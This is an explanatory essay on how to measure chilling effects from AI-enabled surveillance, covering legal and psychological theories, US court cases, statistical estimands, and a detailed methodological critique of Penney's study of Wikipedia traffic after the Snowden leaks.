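# Measuring AI harms that show up only as things people stop doing

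## How an AI system can make people hold back

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from lawful behaviour because they fear what may follow if someone watches, records or punishes it. The phrase comes from American law. The legal scholar Paul Freund used it in a 1951 article, and in the late 1950s and 1960s the US Supreme Court built a doctrine on the idea while striking down overreaching anti-communist statutes, as Jonathon Penney recounts in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022). In those cases, people feared being watched by the state. Today they may fear being watched by an AI system, or by a company, employer or police force that reads what the system has stored.

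Three invented cases illustrate the range. A patient in a US state that bans abortion wants to ask a chatbot where she could legally get one. She has heard that police can obtain chat records, so she closes the window without typing anything. An engineer spots a fault in a product and decides not to message the safety team, because his employer uses an AI tool to scan staff messages and nobody has told him what it looks for. A resident of a small city drafts a post criticising a police operation, imagines a program matching the post to her name and face, and deletes it.

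Unasked questions, unsent messages and deleted posts are examples of suppressed actions, which are lawful actions a person would have taken if the AI system had not existed or if they had not known about it. Suppressed actions are hard to measure mostly because nobody observes what would have happened without the system, so researchers have to estimate this counterfactual. A shoplifter who avoids a shop with cameras does not count as a case of chilling, because shoplifting is unlawful.

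### From deployment to silence

In the engineer's case, the harm depends on several steps. His employer deploys the scanning tool. He learns of it, perhaps from an announcement or from a rumour after a colleague lost her job, and guesses at what he hasn't been told. He weighs the risk of writing and keeps quiet, so the company loses a warning it needed. Any of these steps can fail to happen. If staff never read the announcement, or read it and aren't worried, the tool deters nobody. If the engineer tells the safety team in person, his silence on the messaging system does very little harm.

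In *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance*, Büchi, Festic and Latzer (2022) proposed a testable model of the middle of this chain. Dataveillance is the automated, continuous and unspecific collection, retention and analysis of people's digital traces. In the model, a stronger sense of dataveillance raises the probability that a person assigns to a bad outcome, which makes their attitude to the behaviour less favourable and so lowers their intention to engage in it. The model stops at intention, so it leaves open how often people who mean to keep quiet actually do. Büchi and his co-authors also hypothesize that the effect accumulates, because each data scandal reminds people of the collection and slightly lowers the general level of free communication.

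Nothing in the chain depends directly on what the system can do. Suppose that a person acts only when

$$B > p \times H$$

where B is what she expects to gain, H is how bad the feared consequence would be, and p is the probability she gives it. Both p and H are beliefs. An employer who announces a scanner and never switches it on can raise p as far as one who runs it day and night. A scanner that works perfectly in secret leaves p where it was. It may do harm in other ways, since the employer can still sack people over what it finds, but it chills nobody until word gets out.

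The British consulting firm Cambridge Analytica took data from more than 87 million Facebook profiles and used it in the 2016 US presidential election. The press broke the story in March 2018. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to Penney's book *Chilling Effects*, describes a survey of over 2,200 American social media users a few months later. In it, 42 percent said the scandal had changed how they behaved on Facebook, and another 26 percent said they had changed what they did on other social media. People are not very good at explaining why their behavior changed, so these percentages are weak evidence of the size of the effect. The order of events is more useful, because users could not react to the data collection until they knew about it, and some then changed what they did on platforms the firm had not taken data from.

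### Why people hold back

Scholars disagree about why people decide to keep quiet, so evaluators will look at different people depending on which theory they use.

Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, gave the account that most lawyers still use. The law is uncertain, courts make mistakes, and defending a case costs money, so a rational person who knows that her conduct is lawful must still allow for the chance that a court will find otherwise. Schauer treated this as a branch of decision theory, and the inequality above is roughly his picture, with H standing for a fine, a prison term, damages or the loss of a government benefit. The Supreme Court had reasoned the same way in the libel case *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), where it said that if critics of officials must guarantee every fact, they will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they need to. On this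 theory, the people who hold back most should be those whose lawful behaviour is close to something illegal and those who could not afford a defence. The theory fits the patient but not the engineer, or only badly, because he is afraid of his manager rather than a court.

Penney thinks that the theory rests on bad psychology. He points out that people rarely know the law, and one review of research on deterrence (the reduction of crime by the threat of punishment) found the effects "modest to negligible". This objection may be weaker than it seems, because much of that research concerns offenders, and someone cautious enough to leave a lawful question unasked may well respond to threats more than a burglar does. His other objection is harder to answer. People also hold back when they have no legal penalty to fear, for instance from reading encyclopedia articles about terrorism.

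The work of privacy scholar Daniel Solove from 2006 and 2007 can explain the encyclopedia readers' behavior. He widened H to include harms that no court imposes. A record may leak and embarrass someone, help a thief steal their identity, or put their name on a watch list. He also compared widespread surveillance to pollution because it harms the whole society as people sense how much power the watchers have over them. Chill should then affect anyone whom the record could damage in the wrong hands, including the resident with the deleted post and the engineer. Penney objects that Solove still assumes people weigh risks, which they do erratically where privacy is concerned. Many who say they value privacy trade it away for small rewards. The theory can explain a chill after the fact, but it gives little idea of how large a chill to expect.

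Penney's own proposal mostly leaves out the calculation. People who feel watched, or who are unsure of the rules, do what they think others would do in their place, and they may not notice themselves doing it. Often they stay silent or speak more blandly, but in a group where abuse is the norm, they can end up joining in. He names four factors that strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty, threats aimed at a particular person, and the power of whoever stands behind them. People whose views or habits differ from what they take to be normal therefore have the most to hide, and people already in the mainstream have little to change. Counting posts may also not be enough to measure the effect, because the count stays the same if the resident publishes something milder in place of her draft.

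Some of the support for this theory is shaky. It comes from "watching eye" experiments, in which participants followed norms more closely when shown a picture of a pair of eyes, even though they knew nobody was looking. Such an effect would be hard to explain on Solove's account, since a picture collects no data. But two meta-analyses by Stefanie Northover and colleagues found that these pictures do not make people more generous. Penney reports this result and relies instead on later work that found effects under narrower conditions.

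In all of these accounts, people hold back. In 1975, the psychologists Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo considered that some might do the opposite. Their deindividuation hypothesis predicts that people under surveillance give up some of their individuality and avoid expressing opinions. The rival hypothesis, reactance, predicts that people find a threat to their freedom aversive and respond by asserting their opinions and attacking whoever made the threat. To compare the two, White and Zimbardo threatened participants with having their opinions on marijuana videotaped for the FBI, and separately varied whether any taping took place. This design separates the effect of the threat from the effect of the taping. Hacking With Care's *The “chilling effects” of surveillance on freedom of speech* (2014), which reprints the abstract, reports that surveillance did inhibit speech but also increased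 disrespect for the government. If some people go quiet and others turn defiant, the average change across the population can be near zero even though both groups have changed a good deal.

Some groups are exposed to more surveillance than others. Chula Vista, a Californian border town, began sending police drones to emergency calls in October 2018 and has since flown them 20,000 times. *WIRED* magazine analysed the flights and found that poorer neighbourhoods got more of them, and some residents say they are afraid to use their own backyards. Sensitivity to surveillance may vary less between groups than exposure does. Festic, Büchi and colleagues found in an experiment that reminding people of data surveillance made them less comfortable speaking and searching online. They found no evidence that the effect was larger in some social groups than in others, although women, older people and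 the less educated reported lower comfort overall.

### Cheap scrutiny

Penney and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that AI will make chilling effects much larger because it lets individuals be scrutinized with little human labor. When the FBI tracked alleged communists in the 1950s and 1960s, it relied on wiretaps, opened mail, informants and paper index cards, and people had to read what it collected. Computers later made it easy to collect locations, contacts and purchases. Penney and Schneier say AI can now also go through the contents of communications and answer sophisticated questions about someone's activities, which used to take a human analyst. In the inequality, the shortage of analysts once gave most people a good reason to set p close to zero, and that reason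 is going away.

They also forecast a more conformist society and slower social progress. They argue that same-sex relationships won acceptance only because a counterculture could experiment with them while they were still illegal and widely considered immoral.

This is an argument and a forecast, and the essay contains no measurements of people holding back. As with everything else in this section, the effect also depends on belief, because cheaper scrutiny leads to more silence only if people think the machine is reading and mind that it is. Some may mind being read by a machine less than being read by a person, which Schneier and Penney do not consider.

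### Why ordinary records miss the loss

The usual methods for finding AI harms all depend on something happening. A benchmark, for example, scores a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. A chatbot that answered every abortion question in the set accurately would get full marks even if the patients it might help asked it nothing.

Incident databases record events that somebody reports. One could include the case of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist. In August 2020, dozens of police officers surrounded his New York apartment, apparently because he had used a megaphone at a protest. Officers outside had a facial identification report with a photo from his Instagram account. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* recounts that the charges came to nothing, but Ingram has since toned down his campaigning. He also live-streamed the standoff, and no database would include a viewer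 who decided to skip the next protest after watching it.

Usage logs record only the questions people typed, so at best they might show a fall in one topic. Suppose that 1,000 people a week ask a chatbot about abortion and another 300 would have asked if they had not been afraid of the records. The log would show 1,000 questions, just as it would if nobody was afraid and only 1,000 people wanted to know. There may not even be a fall to find. In an interview summarised in Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), Penney said that the sense of surveillance now shapes "the baseline of how we live". People who have always lived with it have no earlier, freer period to use as a comparison.

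If employees complain less because their employer has started scanning their messages, a manager reading the monthly figures may well conclude that the workplace has improved.

### The courts and the problem of proof

In the United States, plaintiffs have lost cases for lack of evidence. After the civil disorders of 1967 and 1968, Army Intelligence set up a system to gather data on civilians, some of whom sued, claiming that its mere existence chilled lawful political activity. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a five-justice majority of the Supreme Court rejected their suit because they had shown neither objective harm nor a threat of specific future harm. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case explains that they could point to nothing the Army had done to them in particular.

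In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and others told the U.S. Supreme Court that a 2008 surveillance law had made them avoid confidential conversations and pay for costly precautions. The Court ruled against them, holding that people can sue over a threatened injury only if it is "certainly impending", and it treated the precautions as self-inflicted harm. In *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*, Eddington (2026) calls the result a closed loop, in which people cannot sue over surveillance without proving that it reached them, and the government keeps secret whom it has surveilled.

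The Court does not always require so much proof. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, compares these two rulings with *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, in which the justices struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state the names of their large donors. The majority thought the rule would chill association. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the plaintiffs had not had to show any actual burden. The Court has therefore rejected claims of chill for lack of proof but has also accepted one with very little, and better measurement would have been useful in both kinds of case.

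Schauer conceded in 1978 that the behavioural assumptions behind the doctrine were "most likely unprovable". Decades later, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog inside the US executive branch, asked whether the government had assessed the chilling effects of one of its foreign-intelligence programmes. The government answered that it had "no reliable way to do so", as Eddington reports from the board's 2023 review. By then researchers had been working on the problem for years, because Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance in June 2013 let them compare people's behaviour before and after the news. Their studies do not settle the question in *Clapper*, although Eddington thinks they have settled the matter, because a fall in searches across a whole population cannot show that one particular lawyer lost one particular conversation. The evaluator of an AI system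 has an easier task than a plaintiff, because the evaluator can estimate the loss across all users without naming any of them.

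## Defining and counting an action that did not happen

Before evaluators can size a chilling effect, they have to settle what they are counting. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, ask researchers to state the quantity they want to estimate "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model". For a chilling effect, that quantity is the number of lawful actions people would have taken without the AI system, minus the number they take with it. The average loss per person is

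$$\Delta = E[Y(0)] - E[Y(1)]$$

where Y(0) is the number of actions a person takes in some period if the system is absent, Y(1) is the number she takes if it is present, and E means the average over everyone. Suppose that staff at a firm would send an average of 2 safety warnings a year without a message scanner, and send 1.5 with one. Then Δ is 0.5, and a firm of 1,000 people loses 500 warnings a year. Researchers estimate the counterfactual, Y(0), from other people, other times or other topics.

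"Without the system" can mean several things. Without the scanner, staff still have a messaging service, so the comparison is simple. But without a chatbot, nobody can ask it anything, so Y(0) is zero and the loss is negative. For questions put to a chatbot, a more useful comparison is the same chatbot with users who have no reason to fear its records. An evaluator could instead count questions asked anywhere, including to search engines and doctors. By that count, a chatbot might raise the total while still frightening some people off, because others will ask a machine what they would be embarrassed to ask a doctor.

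The measured loss also depends on when a study starts and how long it runs. Büchi and colleagues expect communication to drop sharply after each data scandal and then recover most, but not all, of the way. A study of the first month after a scandal would therefore find a much larger loss than a study of the whole year. A study that starts just before the latest scandal would use an already lowered level as its Y(0) and miss the earlier losses.

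Δ is also a net figure, so extra posts written in defiance can offset the posts that people drop out of fear. The gross loss would be E[max(Y(0) − Y(1), 0)], but estimating it takes further assumptions because nobody can observe both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same person. An evaluator can estimate Δ separately for groups likely to react differently, such as citizens and noncitizens.

### How low awareness hides an effect

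Because the chill depends on awareness, an average over everyone can be small while the effect on those who know about the system is large. Let a be the share of people who are aware of the system, and c the proportion by which they cut back. If aware and unaware people would otherwise act equally often, and the unaware carry on as before, then

$$\frac{\Delta}{E[Y(0)]} = a \times c$$

If 20 percent of people are aware and they cut back by 25 percent, the total falls by only 5 percent. The number of observations needed to detect an effect is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so detecting a 5 percent fall takes about 25 times as many observations as detecting a 25 percent fall.

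An evaluator who has measured awareness can divide the 5 percent fall in total queries by the 20 percent of people who were aware of the system to estimate that those people cut back by 25 percent. This estimate depends on the awareness figure. If only 10 percent had actually heard of the system, the same fall would mean that they had cut back by half. The estimate will also be wrong if aware people use the service more than average, as people who follow privacy news may. If the aware 20 percent would have made 40 percent of the queries, their 25 percent cut lowers the total by 10 percent rather than 5. People who have never heard of the system may also cut back because their friends did, as Penney's theory of conformity would predict.

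The 5 percent figure is the loss today, while the 25 percent figure is a better guide to what might happen if news of a court case made the system widely known. The 25 percent may be too high, since the people who already know about the system could be the most worried.

### Breaking a fall into parts

Suppose that a chatbot company, going by the trend of recent months, expects 100,000 sensitive queries in a week and records 88,000. The numbers in this example are invented. It would be easy to announce that fear had silenced 12 percent of queries, but the missing 12,000 could break down like this:

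| Part of the fall | Queries | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression: users ask nowhere | 4,000 | Experiments that vary the fear; surveys about avoided questions |
| Displacement: users ask on another service | 5,000 | Traffic to rival services; volunteers who let researchers log all their devices |
| Substitution: users do something better, such as ringing a clinic | 0 | Clinic call records; follow-up interviews |
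| Changed interest: the topic has left the news | 3,000 | Counts of news stories; queries from places the feared event does not affect |
| Changed recording: the company counts differently | 0 | Software change logs; a second, independent count |

The 3,000 queries lost to fading news would have disappeared even without the system, so the company's forecast was too high and the correct counterfactual was 97,000. The 5,000 displaced queries did leave because of the system, but people asked them on other services. Across all services, users asked 93,000 questions instead of 97,000, so 4,000 were suppressed.

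Evaluators often cannot see displacement in their data. After the Snowden leaks, use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that does not profile its users, rose and stayed up. Some people take conversations offline. In a 2014 Norwegian survey that Büchi and colleagues cite, 26 percent of respondents said they had chosen to talk face to face because they were unsure how their digital traces might be used. Displaced questions can still cause harm if the other service gives worse answers, but this harm is different from the harm of silence and usually smaller.

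Changed interest could explain a decline whenever the period before the event was unusual. In *Self-Censorship Under Law*, Wang and Mayer (2022) studied Twitter posts from Hong Kong before and after China imposed a national security law on the city in June 2020. They found a lasting fall in posts on sensitive political topics, but concede that the mass protests of 2019 may have made such posts unusually common before the law.

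An unnoticed change in what gets recorded can look like a change in what people do. For his 2016 article *Chilling Effects*, Penney used counts from the website stats.grok.se to compare traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics before and after the Snowden leaks. Two Wikipedia editors with the user names The ed17 and Tony1 reported in *Wikipedia's traffic statistics understated by nearly one-third* (2014) that the site left out mobile views, which made up 31.6 percent of views of the English Wikipedia in August 2014. Readers who switched from a laptop to a phone would therefore have looked like readers who had stopped reading. This probably explains little of Penney's result, because traffic to his comparison articles barely fell even though their counts had the same gap. It could explain some of it if readers of the terrorism articles moved to phones faster.

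Evaluators often estimate suppression as what remains after subtracting the other parts, so the estimate includes the errors in all of those parts. If the company knows displacement only to within 2,000 queries and lost interest only to within 1,500, suppression could be anywhere from 500 to 7,500. Even a rough direct estimate from a survey or an experiment is therefore worth having.

### Choosing the topics before seeing the results

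An evaluator also has to choose a sensitive set of topics that people might be afraid of and a comparison set of similar topics that should not frighten anyone. The evaluator then uses the comparison set to estimate what would have happened to the sensitive set without the fear.

The safest starting point is a list that someone else drew up for another purpose, because the evaluator cannot have tuned it to the result. Penney used keywords that a US government department uses to monitor social media, and Wang and Mayer used terms that chat apps in mainland China censor. But these lists include many words that would worry hardly anyone. Penney's 48 topics, for example, include Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan.

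Independent raters can identify the frightening topics. Penney recruited 415 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They rated every topic from 1 to 5 on four questions, such as how likely they would be to avoid it if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Nigeria averaged 1.71. Improvised explosive devices had the highest average, 2.86, which was still below the scale's midpoint of 3. Penney notes that his raters may not resemble Wikipedia's readers. Someone evaluating a chatbot should recruit raters from its users, including those with the most to lose.

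These ratings became important in court after the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, sued the US National Security Agency over its surveillance and submitted an expanded version of Penney's analysis. The Justice Department asked a statistician to check it. *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) plotted traffic to the four most-viewed articles, which were the four on countries, and found no sign that June 2013 had affected it. Penney objected in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019) that these were among the least sensitive articles in the set, so nobody should expect a chill there. His objection seems right, but it also counts against his own method of adding up the views of all 48 articles, because the most popular articles dominate the sum. The 31 articles that he later singled out as most sensitive received only a third of the views in May 2013.

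The comparison set should attract similar readers and respond to the same news, but the feared event should not affect it, and these requirements conflict. Penney drew his set from the same government document, choosing 25 articles about security agencies. He reasoned that a more neutral set would differ from the terrorism articles in too many unknown ways. Salzberg replied that views of a proper comparison set would have followed the same trend as views of the sensitive set before June 2013. In Penney's model, views of the terrorism articles were rising up to then, while views of the security articles showed no clear trend and views of another comparison set, on infrastructure, were falling. The criticism is serious because if two sets of topics were already following different trends, a further difference after the event is weak evidence that the event caused it.

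Choosing topics after seeing the results can make a chilling effect appear where there is none. If an analyst runs independent tests on 20 topics that nobody is avoiding, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 percent. If the analyst then labels that topic "sensitive", the false alarm will look like a chilling effect. Selecting topics because they used to be popular causes a subtler error, since anything picked at its peak is likely to fall. Wang and Mayer ran this risk when they extended their sensitive list by hand from the most popular hashtags of the Hong Kong users they were studying. They had some protection because they also took their non-sensitive topics from popular hashtags, and those held steady.

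Removing one article from Penney's set of 48 changed his results substantially. The article on Hamas usually had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza. With that article included, views of the whole set fell by almost 30 percent in June 2013, and the trend afterwards did not change significantly. Without it, the fall was just under 20 percent, and a rise of about 30,000 views a month turned into a decline of about 33,000 a month. Penney reported both versions and had a good reason to remove an extreme case. But he chose to remove it after seeing the data, and the lasting decline, the more alarming of his two findings, appears only without it.

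Evaluators can also choose different cut-offs for which topics count as sensitive. Penney counted 31 articles as most sensitive in 2016 and 23 in his 2019 reply, using a median of the ratings as the cut-off each time. An evaluator could avoid a cut-off by checking whether views fell more for topics with higher ratings.

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before seeing any outcomes. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, reports a preregistered field experiment. For a study of usage logs, the plan should contain both lists of topics, the dates, and a rule for extreme cases, such as dropping any topic that reaches ten times its normal traffic. That rule would have removed the topic of Hamas before anyone looked at the trend. If the logs already exist, someone who has not seen them can still draw up the lists.

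Evaluators should also check that their lists catch what they are meant to catch. Wang and Mayer had reviewers read 100 "sensitive" posts and 100 "non-sensitive" ones. Seven of the sensitive posts had nothing to do with Hong Kong politics, and two of the non-sensitive posts did. The second error may be the larger one because the data contained far more non-sensitive posts, so 2 percent of them could be a big share of all the political posts.

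### Chilling and deterrence

A drop in activity is sometimes intended, as when Google tries to reduce searches for child abuse material. But the same surveillance can both deter illegal activity and chill legitimate activity. Büchi and colleagues describe an experiment by Stoycheff and colleagues (2019) in which people who perceived more government surveillance online were less inclined to break the law there, share political opinions or criticise the government. A total that combines deterred and chilled actions cannot show whether the system did good or harm, so an evaluator has to separate them, for example by having reviewers classify a sample of earlier queries.

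Counting only lawful actions as chilled works for the patient who wants to know where she could legally get an abortion, but it fails in Hong Kong. The national security law there bans speech that the government deems "seditious" or "secessionist", so a resident who deletes a post supporting independence may be avoiding a crime. By the legal test, China's government deterred offences and chilled nobody, a conclusion few people outside that government would accept. Büchi and his co-authors write of "legitimate" behaviour instead, but somebody has to decide what is legitimate, and the evaluator should say who decided and by what standard.

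Other declines are just caution. A user who stops pasting a colleague's medical details into a chatbot has lost nothing worth regretting. Büchi and his co-authors also think it matters what people fear. They describe a graduate student in the United States who wanted to comment on Twitter in 2020 when the president suspended some work-visa renewals, but kept quiet for fear of harming their own upcoming renewal. The co-authors would see no problem if the student had stopped posting because strangers argued back, since disagreement is a proportionate response to an opinion and losing a visa is not. This distinction seems sound, but researchers cannot apply it to usage logs, which do not record why someone stayed silent.

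### Weighing what people lost

Counting every suppressed action as one treats an idle question and a warning about faulty brakes as equal. A weighted loss would be

$$L = \sum_{k,g} v_k \, w_g \, S_{kg}$$

where S is the number of suppressed actions of type k in group g, v is the value of one such action, and w is any extra weight the evaluator gives to that group.

The values can differ enormously. Suppose, to invent some figures again, that one safety report in 200 prevents an accident that would cost $10 million. A single withheld report then costs $50,000 on average, as much as 50,000 unasked questions worth a dollar each. This figure also depends on what other people do. If a second engineer would have reported the same fault a week later, the first engineer's silence only delayed the report by a week, and the loss is limited to whatever happened in that week. The total loss is also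 not always the sum of the individual losses. If a petition needs 10,000 signatures, losing 1,000 of them to fear matters little when 15,000 people would otherwise have signed, but it makes the petition fail when only 10,500 would have.

It also matters who holds back. Four thousand people who each skip one question are probably better off than 400 people who each skip ten, particularly if the 400 have no doctor or lawyer to ask instead. When the graduate student stayed silent, the debate lost someone whom the visa policy directly affected. Some evaluators will give such groups a w above 1, and others will count everyone's loss the same. Data cannot settle this disagreement, so an honest report would first give the unweighted losses for each group and then show how much the total changes under different weights.

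The harmful actions a system deters also need to be weighed against the lawful ones it suppresses. If a system suppresses 4,000 lawful searches and deters 200 harmful ones, it does more good than harm only if the benefit of preventing one harmful search outweighs the harm of suppressing 20 lawful ones. Many people would accept that trade-off for searches that could lead to a bombing, but almost nobody would for searches about pirated films. Schauer held that wrongly suppressing speech is a worse mistake than wrongly allowing it, which is a reason to accept fewer than 20, though this doesn't determine how many fewer. An evaluator can report the 20 to 1 ratio and leave the decision to the people accountable for it.

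## Before-and-after data: interrupted time series

The simplest way to look for a chilling effect is to count an activity before and after people learn of a system, but comparing two averages can mislead. If readers were already losing interest in a topic, the later average would be lower even if nobody was afraid. If interest was growing, the growth could hide a real loss. An interrupted time series partly solves this problem by using many measurements on each side of a dated event, so researchers can see the earlier trend. Researchers have used the design to judge laws and police operations. One team used hospital records of injured cyclists to study a Swedish law on children's bicycle helmets.

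Interrupted time series suits studies of surveillance because news of surveillance can reach everyone at once, leaving no unexposed group for comparison. An evaluator needs only a date and a series of counts, which an AI company will usually have. But the counterfactual comes only from extending the earlier trend, so the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed around the same date.

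### The regression

Researchers usually fit one straight line before the event and another after it, using a single equation called a segmented regression:

$$Y_t = b_0 + b_1 t + b_2 D_t + b_3 (t - T) D_t + e_t$$

Y is the count in month t, and T is the last month before the event. D equals 0 up to month T and 1 afterwards, so b₂ and b₃ affect the fitted count only after the event. The last term, e, is the difference between the actual count and the fitted line in that month.

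The coefficient b₀ is the level at which the series starts, and b₁ is the prior trend, the number of views, questions or posts the series gains each month before the event. The coefficient b₂ is the immediate jump, the gap between the end of the first line and the start of the second. The coefficient b₃ is the change in trend, so the trend after the event is b₁ + b₃, not b₃ alone.

The first line, extended past the event, serves as the counterfactual. Subtracting it from the second line gives the estimated effect at time t, b₂ + b₃(t − T). Suppose the weekly number of questions to a chatbot about some topic was growing by 10 each week until a news story, and that b₂ is −150 and b₃ is −5. Ten weeks after the story, the estimated loss is 200 questions a week, even though the weekly count has been rising by 5 each week since then.

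### Wikipedia after Snowden

On June 6, 2013, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* published the first stories based on documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked. The stories described the agency's collection of phone records and PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from American internet companies. Over the following months, journalists reported on the monitoring of e-mails, online chats and browser histories, and on similar programmes in Britain and elsewhere. The reporting changed what the public knew about surveillance that was already under way.

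Penney's 2016 article, *Chilling Effects*, uses June 2013, when the surveillance leaks began, as the break. Governments had defended the programmes as a way to fight terrorism, so he expected readers to become wary of articles on that subject. He chose 48 Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords from the Department of Homeland Security and added up their views for each month from January 2012 to August 2014. This gave 32 monthly totals, 17 from before the leaks, and about 81 million views in all.

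When Penney's raters said how likely they would be to avoid each topic under government monitoring, the average was 2.62 out of 5. That is on the "unlikely" side of the scale, and only seven topics scored above the midpoint on this question, though Penney takes the average as a sign that the topics could be chilled. An average is also the wrong summary, because a quarter of readers could stay away while most of the others had no worries. The share of raters who answered 4 or 5 would have been more useful.

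Average monthly views fell from 2,775,709 before June 2013 to 2,249,095 afterwards, or by 19 percent. Penney then fitted the segmented regression, which gave an immediate drop of 995,085 views, about a third of May's total. Without the Hamas article, the drop was 693,617, just under 25 percent of May's views, and the trend turned from growth to decline. (He later repeated the analysis for the Wikimedia lawsuit, and the estimates vary somewhat between versions. These are the 2016 figures.)

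The table gives the results for these articles and the comparison groups. Estimates marked "ns" are not statistically significant, meaning chance alone could easily produce them.

| Articles | Monthly trend before | Immediate jump | Change of trend | Monthly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | +47,038 | −995,085 | −35,518 (ns) | +11,521 |
| 47, without Hamas | +41,421 | −693,617 | −67,513 | −26,092 |
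| 30 most sensitive | +26,130 | −225,867 | −38,160 | −12,030 |
| 25 on security agencies | +11,135 (ns) | −24,638 (ns) | −20,466 (ns) | −9,331 |
| 23 of those, without the UN and FBI | +3,090 (ns) | −90,921 | −7,023 (ns) | −3,932 |
| 34 on infrastructure | −11,080 | −12,721 (ns) | +2,432 (ns) | −8,648 |
| 26 most popular | −48,458 (ns) | −1,716,643 (ns) | +177,325 (ns) | +128,867 |
| All English Wikipedia, in millions | +114 | −1,536 | −47 (ns) | +67 |

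The Hamas article alone could reverse the later trend because its views spiked in July 2014, the second-last month of the series. A point near the end of a line tilts it more than a point in the middle. The article had about 1.15 million more views than usual that month, which adds roughly 24,600 views a month to the slope of the second line. That is about two-thirds of the difference between the two versions. Penney found the problem with Cook's distance, a standard measure of how far a regression's results move when one observation is removed. He could also have kept the article and given the two months of fighting in Gaza their own terms in the equation, which would have used the article's other 30 months of data.

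The estimated loss depends heavily on whether views would have kept following the first line. Extended to August 2014, that line reaches 3.6 million views a month for the 47 articles, but their highest monthly total in the whole period was about 3.2 million. If views would have kept following the line, the loss over 15 months is 18.5 million views. If they would have levelled off at the line's May 2013 value, the loss is 13.5 million, and if they would have returned to their earlier average, it is 8.6 million. The data after June can't show which of these is correct.

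### What happened to other articles

English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15 percent of its views in June 2013, according to the same regression. Fear of the NSA is unlikely to have stopped people reading about football or film stars, so most of this fall probably had another cause, which would have affected the terrorism articles too. *Chilling Effects* subtracts this 15 percent from the 25 percent fall in views of the terrorism articles, leaving 10 points. A ratio makes more sense. If the general decline would have cut every 100 views to 85, and views of the terrorism articles fell to 75, the extra loss is 10 out of 85, or about 12 percent. Either method removes more than half of the original drop.

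Even this correction is rough, because the site-wide total includes mobile views while the article counts cover only desktop views. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, admired the study's methods but pointed out that mobile views were gradually replacing desktop ones. If mobile growth offset some of the decline in the site's total, desktop views across the site may have fallen by more than 15 percent, which would leave less of the articles' decline to attribute to fear. For the lawsuit, Penney also obtained a site total without mobile views, and Salzberg, the Justice Department's statistician, found that it dropped significantly in June 2013 as well.

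The 25 comparison articles on security agencies, taken together, show almost no drop in traffic, but the drop is about 19 percent without the articles on the United Nations and the FBI, which had months of extreme traffic. *Chilling Effects* calls this 19 percent drop insignificant in its text, but the table in its appendix gives a p-value of 0.010, meaning a change this large would appear by chance only about once in a hundred times. Traffic to the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles fell by 26 percent, only 7 percentage points more than traffic to the remaining comparison articles.

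Penney then corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of a month above the trend line to follow another month above it. He reports that the drop for the security articles shrank to 7 percent and was no longer significant, while the drop for the terrorism articles stayed at 25 percent. The correction widened the difference between the two drops from 7 percentage points to 18. Both versions are defensible, so the comparison supports a larger drop for the terrorism articles but doesn't establish how much larger.

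Another weakness of the security group is that the leaks may have brought it new readers. It includes the articles on espionage and the CIA, and stories about spying probably sent people to both. Penney noted that an article connected with the NSA might bias the group, but he kept these two. The new readers would hide part of any general decline and make the terrorism articles look worse by comparison.

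For the popular articles, the lack of a significant drop is weak evidence that their views held steady. The standard errors in Penney's appendix imply a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 29 percent to a rise of about 15 percent. The interval for the full set of security articles is about as wide. Views of either group could have fallen as far as views of the terrorism articles without the regression detecting it. The infrastructure articles, on subjects such as bridges and airports, are better evidence because their interval excludes a fall of more than about 18 percent, but their views were already declining before the leaks.

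News coverage could also have reduced interest in terrorism without frightening anyone. A commentary on the website Strategic Study India (2016) suggests that months of stories about the NSA distracted people from the subject. Distraction should affect the mild topics as well as the alarming ones, whereas fear should mostly affect the alarming ones.

Penney's tables allow a rough test. The coefficients in regressions of this kind are additive, so subtracting those for the 30 most sensitive articles from those for all 47 gives the coefficients for the other 17. Nearly all of these cover topics that his raters found mild, such as Nigeria, Somalia and pirates. Views of these articles dropped by about 22 percent, compared with 25 or 26 percent for the sensitive ones. Fear of surveillance seems unlikely to have reduced reading about such mild topics by a fifth.

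Penney's reply to Salzberg includes results more favourable to his case, which imply a drop of about 32 percent in views of the 23 most sensitive articles. Penney also plotted the four topics with the highest ratings (improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate) and found that views of each rose until June 2013 and then fell. So the most alarming topics seem to have lost more readers, although another event that spring complicates this result.

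### The Boston bombing and the summer

On April 15, 2013, two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon. With the Hamas article excluded, that April was the busiest month in Penney's series. The article on ammonium nitrate, a chemical the press linked to the bombs, had 138,363 views that month, compared with an average of 49,316 in March and May. Views of the article on jihad more than doubled around the same time. Salzberg argues that the regression treats this burst of interest as part of the normal trend and then counts its end as a chilling effect.

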